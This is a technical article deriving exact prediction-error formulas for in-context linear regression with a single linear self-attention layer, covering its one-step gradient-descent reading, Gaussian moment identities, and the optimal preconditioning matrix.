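# In-context learning in linear self-attention models: exact formulas for prediction error, bias, variance and noise

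## In-context learning and the linear attention model

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given the line "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 →", a language model will most likely continue with 12. The line doesn't state the rule, multiply by three, so the model has to infer it from the three solved pairs. Those pairs are called the context examples, and the final input, 4, is called the query.

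Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate in-context learning with translation. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model such as GPT-3 can answer "dog". But such a model has already seen French in its training text, so we can't tell from a right answer whether it learned something from the two pairs or only used them to identify a task already stored in its weights. Garg and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on prompts made of numbers, where the experimenter controls the distribution of tasks and knows the best achievable answer.

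### The regression prompt

In the numerical version a task is a vector β of d coefficients, and every prompt has a new one. The prompt shows N inputs, each a vector of d numbers, together with their labels:

$$y_i=\beta^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \beta\sim\mathcal N(0,\psi^2 I),\quad x_i\sim\mathcal N(0,H),\quad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here ψ² is the variance of each coefficient across tasks, H is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. After the N pairs comes a query x from the same input distribution, and the model must predict its label y. Test prompts have the same form, but their number of examples, M, may differ from N. The opening example has d = 1, β = 3 and σ² = 0. The notation follows *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023).

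Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on the query over many such prompts. Because β changes from prompt to prompt, the weights must encode a procedure for computing a prediction from each prompt's pairs, rather than a fixed set of coefficients.

### Where the setting came from

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noise-free prompts with d = 20. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the optimal method for this problem. Memorisation cannot explain this, because training included 32 million task vectors and even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. A baseline that estimated β by averaging label times input over the examples did far worse than the transformer. A trained linear attention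 layer computes the same average and then multiplies it by one matrix.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed by construction that a few transformer layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, or update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. Their trained models' predictions closely matched those of least squares on noise-free problems, and changed from one standard predictor to another as the depth of the network and the noise in the data varied.

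A month later, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave a much simpler construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They removed the softmax from attention and found that a single layer could then perform one step of gradient descent. They also trained such layers, mostly with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared the trained weights with their hand-built ones. After a correction for scale, averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent became less accurate together. This is good evidence that training finds the construction, though only for small noise-free problems, and proofs followed in 2023. The paper itself expects linear attention to explain only a limited part of what transformers do.

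### From softmax attention to linear attention

An attention layer acts on a matrix whose columns are tokens, the units of the prompt. In the regression setting each context example makes one token, with the input stacked on top of its label. The query has no label to stack, so a zero fills the gap:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&\cdots&x_N&x\\ y_1&y_2&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. The layer's output has the same shape, and the prediction ŷ is its bottom-right entry, which held the zero in the input.

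Softmax attention, in the form that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write down, computes

$$E+W^PW^VE\cdot\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^KE)^\top W^QE}{\rho}\right).$$

The four W's are learned matrices (projection, value, key and query) and ρ is a scaling constant. Inside the brackets stands a table of scores, one for every pair of tokens. The softmax works down each column and replaces a score s_i by exp(s_i)/Σ_k exp(s_k), which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one. Each token then moves by a weighted average of the transformed tokens. (The query matrix W^Q acts on every token. It shares a name with the query input and nothing more.)

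Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. With no nonlinearity between them, the four matrices matter only through two products, V = W^P W^V and W = (W^K)^⊤W^Q, and with ρ = N the layer becomes

$$E+\frac1N\,V\,E\,E^\top W\,E.$$

Removing the softmax changes the model, because the attention weights can then be negative and need not sum to one. It also makes every entry of the output a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, and the average of a polynomial over Gaussian data has a closed form. The later comparison with other models covers whether softmax attention behaves the same way.

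### Reducing the layer to one matrix

Most of V and W has no influence on the prediction. The bottom right entry of the output depends only on the last row of V, and since the last column of E is (x, 0), only on the first d columns of W. Let the last row of V be (a^⊤, v), with a vector a and a number v. Let the first d columns of W consist of a d by d matrix A above a row c^⊤. The term E in front contributes its own corner entry, which is zero, and so

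$$\hat y=\begin{pmatrix}a^\top & v\end{pmatrix}\frac1N\begin{pmatrix}\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+xx^\top&\sum_i y_ix_i\\ \sum_i y_ix_i^\top&\sum_i y_i^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A\\ c^\top\end{pmatrix}x.$$

Multiplying out gives four terms, all divided by N:

- $v\,(\sum_i y_ix_i)^\top A\,x$, which links labels to inputs;
- $v\,(\sum_i y_i^2)\,c^\top x$, in which squaring has removed the labels' signs;
- $a^\top(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+xx^\top)A\,x$, which contains no labels at all;
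- $(a^\top\sum_i y_ix_i)(c^\top x)$, which keeps only the part of the sum that lies along the single direction a.

If a and c are both zero, only the first term survives. With Γ = vA^⊤ it reads

$$\boxed{\;\hat y=x^\top\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\Big)\;}$$

or in words, query times Γ times the average of label times input. At test time M takes the place of N in the average. For d = 20 the matrices V and W hold 882 numbers between them, of which 441 reach the prediction. Dropping a and c leaves 401, and v and A enter only through their product, so the 400 entries of Γ describe the layer completely.

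The first halving doesn't restrict the model's predictions, because those entries never affect the output. Setting a and c to zero does need justification, and the papers justify it differently. Zhang and colleagues start training at a point where both are zero and prove that they stay zero under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. They stay zero because flipping the signs of β and every noise term flips the sign of every label, and the flipped prompt is exactly as likely as the original. When a = c = 0, the prediction error also changes sign. The derivative of the prediction with respect to a contains no labels, and the derivative with respect to c contains only their squares, so neither changes. The gradient is an average of error times derivative, so the two prompts' contributions cancel and the gradients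 with respect to a and c are zero.

This proves that a and c stay at zero, but not that zero is optimal. For noise-free labels, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that some choice of V and W with a = c = 0 reaches the global minimum of the loss, whatever the input covariance. For noisy labels and inputs with H = I, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that every global minimum gives a prediction of the boxed form. Wu and colleagues allow both noise and a general H, but set a and c to zero by assumption. They then train Γ directly, which makes the loss convex. The loss is not convex as a function of v and A together, because the two enter as a product.

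Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set only a to zero. They expect this by symmetry when the task vectors favour no direction, but do not offer a proof. They keep c, so their predictor has an extra term in the sum of squared labels. Keeping c is the more cautious choice for a model trained on finitely many prompts, because the cancellation described above is exact only in the average over all prompts.

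The query's product xx^⊤ appears in the top left block of the matrix. Ahn and colleagues mask out this product, while Zhang and colleagues keep it. When a = 0, the block does not affect the prediction, so both conventions give the same prediction.

Notation differs between the papers, and the letter Γ is the worst trap.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
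| Task vector | β | w | w |
| Input covariance | H | Λ | I/d |
| Label-noise variance | σ² | 0 in training | ρ |
| Examples per training prompt | N | N | ℓ |
| Learned d by d matrix | Γ | Γ⁻¹ | d times the first d columns of Γ |

### One step of gradient descent

The boxed formula has a second reading. Suppose someone wanted to fit coefficients b to the context examples by gradient descent on the squared loss

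$$L(b)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N(b^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(b)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(b^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

At b = 0 the gradient is minus the average of label times input. A step from there with step size Γ lands on

$$b_1=0-\Gamma\,\nabla L(0)=\Gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i,$$

and predicting with b₁ gives x^⊤b₁, which is the boxed formula. Ordinary gradient descent has a single number η as its step size, the case Γ = ηI. A full matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, and the usual name for this is preconditioning.

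The matrix Γ is needed whenever the inputs are not equally spread in all directions. Zhang and colleagues note that with many noise-free examples, the average of y_i x_i tends to Hβ, so a step without Γ predicts x^⊤Hβ instead of x^⊤β. A Γ close to H⁻¹ approximately cancels the factor H. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives the same intuition for what the layer should learn. For prompts of finite length, the optimal Γ is a shrunken version of H⁻¹, as will follow from the exact formula for the error.

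Once a and c are zero, the gradient-descent interpretation explains rather little by itself. Any predictor that is linear in the average of label times input can be written as one gradient step from zero with some matrix step size, so the equivalence is an identity that holds for any Γ. The layer does not compute a gradient in any further sense, and its weights do not change. The more informative results are that training arrives at this form and which Γ it selects. The interpretation becomes more useful with depth, since Ahn and colleagues show that a stack of L such layers performs L successive steps.

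### Two dimensions, three examples

Let β = (2, −1), with noise-free labels. The inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then have labels 2, 1 and −2. The query is (2, 1), whose true label is 3. The prompt matrix is

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&2\\0&1&2&1\\2&1&-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of label times input is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) − 2·(0, 2) = (3, −3), and the average is (1, −1). If Γ is the identity matrix, then b₁ = (1, −1) and the prediction is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, well short of 3. If pretraining used inputs with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, a natural choice for Γ would be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ½. That gives b₁ = (1, −½) and a prediction of 1.5.

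Every label in this prompt is correct, so the error must have another origin. The average of x_i x_i^⊤ over the three inputs is

$$S=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and Sβ = (1, −1) is exactly the average that the layer computed. Multiplying by S⁻¹ would recover β and with it the right answer. But Γ was fixed in pretraining, before these three inputs existed, and it can match S⁻¹ only by luck.

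### Risk, least squares and ridge regression

A single prompt proves nothing about a model, so the theory works with an average. The in-context risk of a matrix Γ on prompts with M examples is

$$R_M(\Gamma)=\mathbb E\,(\hat y-y)^2,$$

where the expectation runs over the task vector, the inputs, the label noise and the query. The query's own label contains noise of variance σ² that no method can predict. Subtracting it leaves the excess risk, R_M(Γ) − σ², which equals the mean squared distance between ŷ and the noise-free answer β^⊤x. (Wu and colleagues use "excess" for the distance from the lowest risk that any Γ can reach, a smaller quantity.)

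Two classical methods serve as yardsticks. Let X be the matrix with the M context inputs as rows and let **y** be the vector of their labels. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the context examples. When X^⊤X is invertible they are

$$\hat\beta_{\rm LS}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf y.$$

With fewer examples than dimensions many coefficient vectors fit perfectly, and the usual convention, which Garg and colleagues follow, is to take the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖b‖² on large coefficients to the sum of squared errors, which changes the solution to

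$$\hat\beta_{\rm ridge}=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf y.$$

For the Gaussian prompts defined above, the penalty λ = σ²/ψ² makes ridge regression the best possible predictor.

Dividing through by M shows that each method multiplies X^⊤**y**/M, the average of label times input, by a matrix. For least squares the matrix is S⁻¹ and for ridge regression it is (S + (λ/M)I)⁻¹, both computed from each prompt's inputs. For linear attention it is the constant Γ. Mahankali and colleagues observe that the linear attention layer cannot reproduce ridge regression exactly, because the layer's output is a low-degree polynomial in the context inputs and a matrix inverse is not.

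The next table shows the results of these methods on the three-example prompt, first with correct labels and then with the first label lowered from 2 to 1.4. The true answer is 3.

| Method | Matrix | Correct labels | First label 0.6 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, Γ = I | I | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Linear attention, Γ diagonal with entries 1 and ½ | Γ | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Least squares | S⁻¹ | 3.00 | 2.40 |
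| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (S + I/3)⁻¹ | 1.76 | 1.38 |

Least squares predicts perfectly when the labels are correct, because the labels are then noise-free and the inputs span both dimensions. Its prediction also changes the most when a label is wrong. The other methods are less accurate on clean data but less sensitive to a wrong label. This tradeoff hurts them on this prompt, but it can help when labels are noisier or there are more dimensions.

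### Three sources of randomness

For a test prompt with M examples, substituting y_i = β^⊤x_i + ε_i into the boxed formula splits the error into two pieces:

$$\hat y-\beta^\top x=x^\top(\Gamma S-I)\beta\;+\;x^\top\Gamma\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\varepsilon_ix_i.$$

Label noise appears only in the second piece, which is zero without noise. In the example with Γ = I, the lowered label contributes −0.4.

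The inputs in the prompt enter through S. Even with perfect labels, the first piece is generally not zero, because S varies between prompts while Γ does not. In the example it equals −2, five times the contribution of the wrong label. This is input-sampling error, and it shrinks as M grows and S approaches H. The inputs also appear in the second piece, where they determine how strongly a given noise term moves the prediction. The result of an average therefore depends on whether it runs over the inputs or holds them fixed. For example, Wu and colleagues hold X fixed in their result for ridge regression but average over X for the attention layer.

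The pretraining data affect the model's predictions through Γ. Zhang and colleagues take the limit of infinitely many training prompts, in which Γ is deterministic. Real pretraining uses a finite number of prompts. Wu and colleagues train on T prompts, each with its own task vector, so a second run with new prompts would give a somewhat different Γ. Lu and colleagues distinguish the number n of training prompts from the number k of different task vectors among them, called the task diversity. The two numbers are equal in Wu and colleagues' design. When n exceeds k, the same task vector β appears in several prompts, each with new inputs and new noise.

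Because pretraining uses a limited list of tasks, Lu and colleagues compute two test errors, one for new task vectors and one for vectors from the list. Letey uses the difference between these errors to measure task generalisation. If the difference is zero, the model does no better on pretraining tasks than on new ones. A large difference suggests that Γ has adapted to the particular vectors on the list.

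## Gaussian moment identities

Computing the in-context risk requires averaging the squared error. The error is the sum of x^⊤(ΓS − I)β, which comes from the inputs, and x^⊤Γ(1/M)Σε_ix_i, which comes from the label noise. The product of these two terms averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else, so only the average square of each term is needed.

In the noise part, products ε_iε_k with i ≠ k average to zero, and each remaining term contains two coordinates of one context input and two of the query. The query and the context input are independent, so averaging over the inputs requires only their covariance H.

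The other piece takes more work. Averaging its square over the query turns xx^⊤ into H and leaves

$$\beta^\top(S\Gamma^\top-I)\,H\,(\Gamma S-I)\,\beta.$$

Multiplying out produces the term β^⊤SASβ, where A = Γ^⊤HΓ. Each entry of S is an average of products of two input coordinates, so SAS contains products of four coordinates. H does not directly give the average of these four-coordinate products.

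### Isserlis' theorem

For Gaussian variables with mean zero, covariances determine the average of every product. Leon Isserlis published the rule in 1918. A pairing splits an even number of variables into pairs so that each variable belongs to exactly one pair. The average of the product is then a sum over all pairings:

$$\mathbb E[z_1z_2\cdots z_{2k}]=\sum_{\text{pairings}}\;\prod_{(i,j)}\mathbb E[z_iz_j].$$

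Four variables have three pairings, which gives

$$\mathbb E[z_1z_2z_3z_4]=\mathbb E[z_1z_2]\,\mathbb E[z_3z_4]+\mathbb E[z_1z_3]\,\mathbb E[z_2z_4]+\mathbb E[z_1z_4]\,\mathbb E[z_2z_3].$$

If all four variables are the same standard Gaussian z, each of the three pairings contributes 1, so E[z⁴] = 3. In general, 2k variables have (2k)!/(2^k k!) pairings, which is 15 for six variables and 105 for eight. A product of an odd number of variables averages to zero because flipping every sign leaves the distribution unchanged.

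The theorem follows from the identity E[exp(t^⊤z)] = exp(½t^⊤Ct), where C is the covariance matrix of z. The coefficient of t₁t₂t₃t₄ on the left is E[z₁z₂z₃z₄]. On the right, it comes only from the quadratic term of the exponential series, (½t^⊤Ct)²/2. The square contains each pairing twice, once in each order, and dividing by 2 leaves one copy. The same counting works for any even number of variables.

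### The fourth moment of one input

Let x have covariance H and let A be any fixed d by d matrix. The entry of xx^⊤Axx^⊤ in row i and column j is the sum over k and l of x_i x_k A_kl x_l x_j, and Isserlis' theorem gives

$$\mathbb E[x_ix_kx_lx_j]=H_{ik}H_{lj}+H_{il}H_{kj}+H_{ij}H_{kl}.$$

Summed against A_kl, the product H_ik H_lj becomes an entry of HAH, H_il H_kj becomes an entry of HA^⊤H, and H_ij H_kl becomes H_ij times the trace of AH. Therefore

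$$\boxed{\;\mathbb E[xx^\top A\,xx^\top]=H(A+A^\top)H+\operatorname{tr}(AH)\,H\;}$$

For A = H = I the right side is (d + 2)I. Multiplying by bᵀ on the left and b on the right, for a fixed vector b, gives the scalar identity E[(x·b)²|x|²] = (d + 2)|b|². We can check this by rotating the axes so that b points along the first one and taking |b| = 1. The left side is then E[x₁²(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)], in which x₁⁴ contributes 3 and each of the other d − 1 products contributes 1, for a total of d + 2.

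### The second moment of the sample covariance

The matrix SAS is 1/M² times a double sum of x_ix_i^⊤Ax_kx_k^⊤ over the context examples. In M(M − 1) of the terms i and k differ, the two inputs are independent, and the average is HAH. In the other M terms i = k and the boxed identity applies. For symmetric A it gives 2HAH + tr(AH)H, and adding everything up yields

$$\boxed{\;\mathbb E[SAS]=\frac{M+1}{M}\,HAH+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(AH)}{M}\,H\;}$$

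Wu and colleagues prove this as a lemma and use it to derive their exact risk formula. The same expression, with identity covariance, appears in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), a theory of training without gradients. There, the average is over random search directions instead of context examples.

When A = H = I the result is

$$\mathbb E[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{M}\Big)I.$$

With infinitely many examples, S and S² would both equal I, so the extra (d + 1)/M comes entirely from sampling. The j-th diagonal entry of S² is the sum of the squares of the d entries in row j of S. The d − 1 off-diagonal entries have mean 0 and variance 1/M. The diagonal entry has mean 1 and variance 2/M, since E[z⁴] − 1 = 2. Each of the d entries therefore contributes 1/M, for a total of d/M, and the diagonal entry contributes another 1/M. In the boxed formula, the d is the trace, and the 1 comes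 from the pairing that produced HA^⊤H.

The fluctuation is large unless M is much larger than d. With d = 20, the extra term is 1.05 at M = 20 examples, 0.53 at M = 40 and 0.05 at M = 400.

If the inputs have different variances λ_1, …, λ_d along the eigenvectors of H, the formula with A = I gives an extra term of λ_j(λ_j + tr H)/M in direction j. Dividing this by λ_j², the value without sampling error, gives a relative fluctuation of (1 + tr(H)/λ_j)/M, so tr(H)/λ_j replaces d. For two coordinates with variances 1 and 2, the relative fluctuations are 4/M and 2.5/M. The fluctuation is relatively larger in the direction with the smaller variance because its row of S also contains products with the higher-variance coordinate.

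*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) derives nearly the same quantity for a single example. State-space models compress the prompt into a running state, and comparing them with attention requires knowing how much the product of label and input varies between examples. With ψ² = 1 and inputs rescaled to unit variance, the variance of this product in direction j is λ_j + tr(H) + σ². This equals d + 1 + σ² when every λ is 1, so for d = 20 and σ² = 1 the inputs contribute 21 times as much to the variance as the noise does.

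### Sixth moments

So far the query has been independent of the context inputs, and averaging over it cost only a factor H. Retrieval removes this independence, because a retrieved example is in the prompt precisely because its input lies near the query. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, model a retrieved input as x + r, the query plus a random Gaussian offset. The matrix S then contains xx^⊤. In the squared error the query now appears up to six times, twice on its own account and four times through the two copies of S. The new average is

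$$\mathbb E[xx^\top A\,xx^\top B\,xx^\top],$$

and Isserlis' theorem turns it into 15 terms. Guo and colleagues go through them one by one for H = I. When A and B are symmetric, many of the terms coincide and the sum shortens to

$$4(AB+BA)+2\operatorname{tr}(B)A+2\operatorname{tr}(A)B+\big(\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B+2\operatorname{tr}(AB)\big)I.$$

Setting A = B = I gives 8 + 4d + d² + 2d = (d + 2)(d + 4), so E[(x·b)²|x|⁴] = (d + 2)(d + 4)|b|². As an independent check, we again rotate b onto the first axis and write R for the sum of the other d − 1 squared coordinates. Then E[x₁²(x₁² + R)²] = 15 + 6(d − 1) + (d − 1)(d + 1), which also equals (d + 2)(d + 4). This sixth moment grows like d², whereas the fourth moment grows like d, and the d² growth carries over to the theorem on retrieved examples.

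Guo and colleagues remark that a general covariance complicates the calculation, though the extra work is mostly keeping track of terms. Writing x = H^{1/2}z with a standard Gaussian z reduces the sixth moment to the case H = I, with A replaced by H^{1/2}AH^{1/2} and B by H^{1/2}BH^{1/2}. The offsets r produce many more terms, but those with an odd number of r's average to zero.

A sixth moment can also appear without any retrieval. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, fine-tune a pretrained linear attention layer to answer queries for one fixed task vector β without any context examples. The prompt then consists of the query alone. Every term that contains labels vanishes, and what remains is a^⊤xx^⊤Ax, the label-free term that pretraining had left at zero. Suppose H = I, and fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, so that A stays at the identity.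 The best a is then some multiple cβ of the task vector, and the layer predicts c(β·x)|x|² where the correct answer is β·x. By the two checks above, its excess error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\beta\cdot x)^2(1-c|x|^2)^2\big]=|\beta|^2\big(1-2c(d+2)+c^2(d+2)(d+4)\big).$$

The error is smallest at c = 1/(d + 4), where it equals 2|β|²/(d + 4), the value Lee and colleagues report. For d = 20, this is about 8% of the error from always predicting zero. The layer can't remove the unwanted factor |x|², but |x|² is nearly constant in high dimension, so dividing by a constant works almost as well as dividing by |x|² itself.

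### Eighth moments and operators

Pretraining on a finite number of tasks again raises the order of the moments needed. The gradient of one prompt's loss contains the vector X^⊤**y**/N twice, and the variance of the gradient contains it four times. Since the labels depend on the inputs, one context input can appear eight times in a product. Wu and colleagues bound these averages instead of evaluating them exactly, using the pairing counts 3, 15 and 105 for the fourth, sixth and eighth moments. For instance, they replace the fourth-moment identity with the upper bound 3 tr(AH)H, valid for positive semidefinite A. With A = H = I, the bound is 3d and the true value is d + 2, so the bound is nearly three times too large in high dimension. This is one reason their result for finitely many tasks holds only up to constants, while their risk formula for a given Γ is exact.

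The eighth-order tensors in their paper are a different object. After t training steps, the learned Γ differs from the optimal one by a random matrix. The second moment of that matrix is a linear operator on matrices and has d⁴ entries. One more training step transforms this operator linearly, and describing this transformation fully takes d⁸ entries, about 26 billion for d = 20.

In coordinates where H is diagonal, the risk depends only on how the operator acts on diagonal matrices, which leaves d² numbers to track. An upper bound on those numbers evolves by multiplying polynomials in simple operators, so Wu and colleagues can write down the effect of many steps without computing each one.

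### Inputs that are not Gaussian

How much of this depends on the Gaussian assumption? For the second moment of S the answer is short. Take any input distribution with mean zero and identity covariance. The trace of xx^⊤xx^⊤ is |x|⁴, whose average is d² plus the variance of |x|². The average diagonal entry of E[S²] is therefore

$$1+\frac1M\Big(d-1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(|x|^2)}{d}\Big).$$

The only property of the input distribution that matters here is the variance of an input's squared length. For Gaussian inputs, this variance is 2d, which gives d + 1.

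If the coordinates are independent, each with unit variance and kurtosis κ = E[x_j⁴], the variance of |x|² is d(κ − 1), and d + 1 becomes d + κ − 2. This last expression also follows from the trace of the fourth-moment matrix for one such vector, which Gao and Sener (2022) compute in a lemma in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search*.

| Distribution of each coordinate | κ | d + κ − 2 for d = 20 | for d = 1000 |
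|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 with equal probability | 1 | 19 | 999 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 19.8 | 999.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 21 | 1001 |
| Laplace | 6 | 24 | 1004 |
| Zero with probability 0.9, otherwise Gaussian | 30 | 48 | 1028 |

The sparse distribution more than doubles the fluctuation in 20 dimensions but adds less than 3% in 1000 dimensions. The exact shape of the distribution therefore has little effect in high dimension, at least when A is close to a multiple of the identity.

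For other A, the shape can matter more. The full correction to the fourth-moment matrix is (κ − 3) times the diagonal part of A. If A is concentrated on a few coordinates, this correction can be as large as the Gaussian terms there. *The local convexity of solving systems of quadratic equations* (White, Sanghavi and Ward, 2015) gives an example where the goal is to recover a vector from the squares of its inner products with random inputs. If the vector is (1, 1)/√2, the expected curvature of the loss is positive in all directions with Gaussian inputs but zero in one direction with ±1 inputs.

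In regression, the prediction error as well as a single moment can be insensitive to the shape of the input distribution. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) restates a known theorem for independent coordinates with light tails: as the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion, the error of regularised regression depends on the input distribution only through its mean and variance. The paper finds that this fails when the coordinates have infinite variance, and that the error then depends on how quickly the tails decay. Typical errors shrink faster with more examples than they do for Gaussian inputs, but the probability of a large error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples, instead of exponentially. These results were derived with the replica method, a non-rigorous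 technique from statistical physics, and agree with the paper's simulations.

Linear attention is more sensitive to heavy-tailed inputs than ridge regression, and its risk can be infinite even when the inputs have finite variance. For example, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. With such inputs, E[S²] is infinite, and so is the in-context risk of every Γ except zero. Ridge regression avoids this because it multiplies by the inverse of X^⊤X + λI, which counteracts an unusually large input in a way that a fixed Γ can't.

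Dependence between coordinates can substantially change the Gaussian value d + 1 even when the tails are light. Suppose each input is a standard Gaussian vector times √W, where W is a random scale with mean 1 shared by all coordinates of that input. As *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) shows for a wider family, all three pairings in the fourth moment pick up a factor E[W²], and d + 1 becomes E[W²](d + 2) − 1. The factor multiplies d, so its relative effect doesn't vanish as the dimension grows. Let W be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so that E[W²] = 1.25 and each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3.75, not far from the Gaussian 3. For d = 1000, the shared scale gives 1251.5, a quarter more than the Gaussian 1001. If every coordinate draws its own W instead, each has the same distribution as before, but the result is 1001.75.

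## The exact prediction error and the weights that minimise it

The in-context risk follows in a few lines from the averages of S and S². In the simplest case, the inputs are standard Gaussian (H = I), the task coefficients have variance ψ² = 1, and the weight matrix is Γ = γI, so the layer learns a single number, γ.

The inputs contribute the error x^⊤(γS − I)β. Averaging its square over the query gives |(γS − I)β|², and averaging over β gives the trace of (γS − I)². Since S averages to I and S² to (1 + (d + 1)/M)I,

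$$\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}(\gamma S-I)^2=d\Big[1-2\gamma+\gamma^2\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{M}\Big)\Big].$$

The label noise contributes γ times x^⊤(1/M)Σε_ix_i. Each of the d coordinates of the averaged noise vector has variance σ²/M, so the mean square is γ²dσ²/M. Adding the noise in the query's own label gives the full risk:

$$\boxed{\;R_M(\gamma I)=\sigma^2+d\Big[1-2\gamma+\gamma^2\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{M}\Big)\Big]+\frac{\gamma^2d\sigma^2}{M}\;}$$

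This is a parabola in γ. If γ is too small, the predictions stay too close to zero, and if it is too large, the layer amplifies the random fluctuations of the prompt. For prompts of the training length, M = N, the minimum is at

$$\gamma^*=\frac{N}{N+d+1+\sigma^2},\qquad R_N(\gamma^*I)-\sigma^2=d(1-\gamma^*)=\frac{d\,(d+1+\sigma^2)}{N+d+1+\sigma^2}.$$

The table uses d = 20 and σ² = 1. It reports excess risk divided by d, so a model that always predicts zero scores 1.

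| Examples N | γ* | Excess risk/d at γ* | Excess risk/d at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With γ = 1, the layer uses the plain average of label times input, which was the weak baseline in Garg and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than 22 examples, that average does worse here than always predicting zero.

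The boxed formula also covers test prompts of a different length. If a layer trained with N = 40 receives an infinitely long test prompt, its excess risk falls only to d(1 − γ*)², or 0.13 on the table's scale, because the layer still multiplies its prediction by 0.65 even though there are no fluctuations left to reduce. For noise-free labels and general H, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett bound the error by a term in 1/M plus a term in 1/N². For H = I their bound is d(d + 1)/M + d(d + 1)²/N², which follows from the exact formula by replacing γ* with 1 in the 1/M term and 1 − γ* with (d + 1)/N in the other term.

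### Why perfect labels still act as noisy ones

The noise variance σ² enters γ* and the minimum excess risk only through the sum d + 1 + σ², so the term d + 1 has the same effect as label noise, even when every label is correct.

The layer estimates the first coefficient, β₁, by averaging the products y_i x_{i1}. Even a noiseless label contains the terms β₂x_{i2} + … + β_dx_{id}, which don't depend on β₁ and so act as label noise of variance d − 1. The fluctuation of x_{i1}² adds the remaining 2, as it did in the second moment of S.

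In 20 dimensions, a layer trained on noiseless labels shrinks its predictions as much as it would if the labels had noise of variance 21 and the inputs' sample covariance exactly matched their population covariance. With at least d examples, least squares removes this interference completely, but it can't do this with real label noise.

### The optimal matrix for any input covariance

For general H, let u be the average of label times input in a prompt of M examples. Expanding the square in the risk gives, for every Γ and every M,

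$$R_M(\Gamma)=\sigma^2+\psi^2\operatorname{tr}H-2\psi^2\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma H)+\operatorname{tr}(H\Gamma\tilde H_M\Gamma^\top).$$

After σ² come the variance of the true answer, minus twice its covariance with the prediction, plus the variance of the prediction. The matrix H̃_M is the average of uu^⊤, which follows from the second moment of S:

$$\tilde H_M=\psi^2H\Big(\frac{M+1}{M}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{M}I\Big).$$

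At M = N the derivative with respect to Γ is zero when ΓH̃_N = ψ²H, so the optimal weight matrix is

$$\boxed{\;\Gamma^*=\Big(\frac{N+1}{N}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{N}I\Big)^{-1}\;}$$

Wu and colleagues prove that this minimiser is unique and that its risk is

$$R_N(\Gamma^*)=\sigma^2+\psi^2\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Gamma^*H\Big(\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{N}I+\frac1NH\Big)\Big).$$

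Any other matrix has a higher risk, by an amount that is quadratic in its distance from Γ*:

$$R_N(\Gamma)-R_N(\Gamma^*)=\operatorname{tr}\big(H(\Gamma-\Gamma^*)\tilde H_N(\Gamma-\Gamma^*)^\top\big).$$

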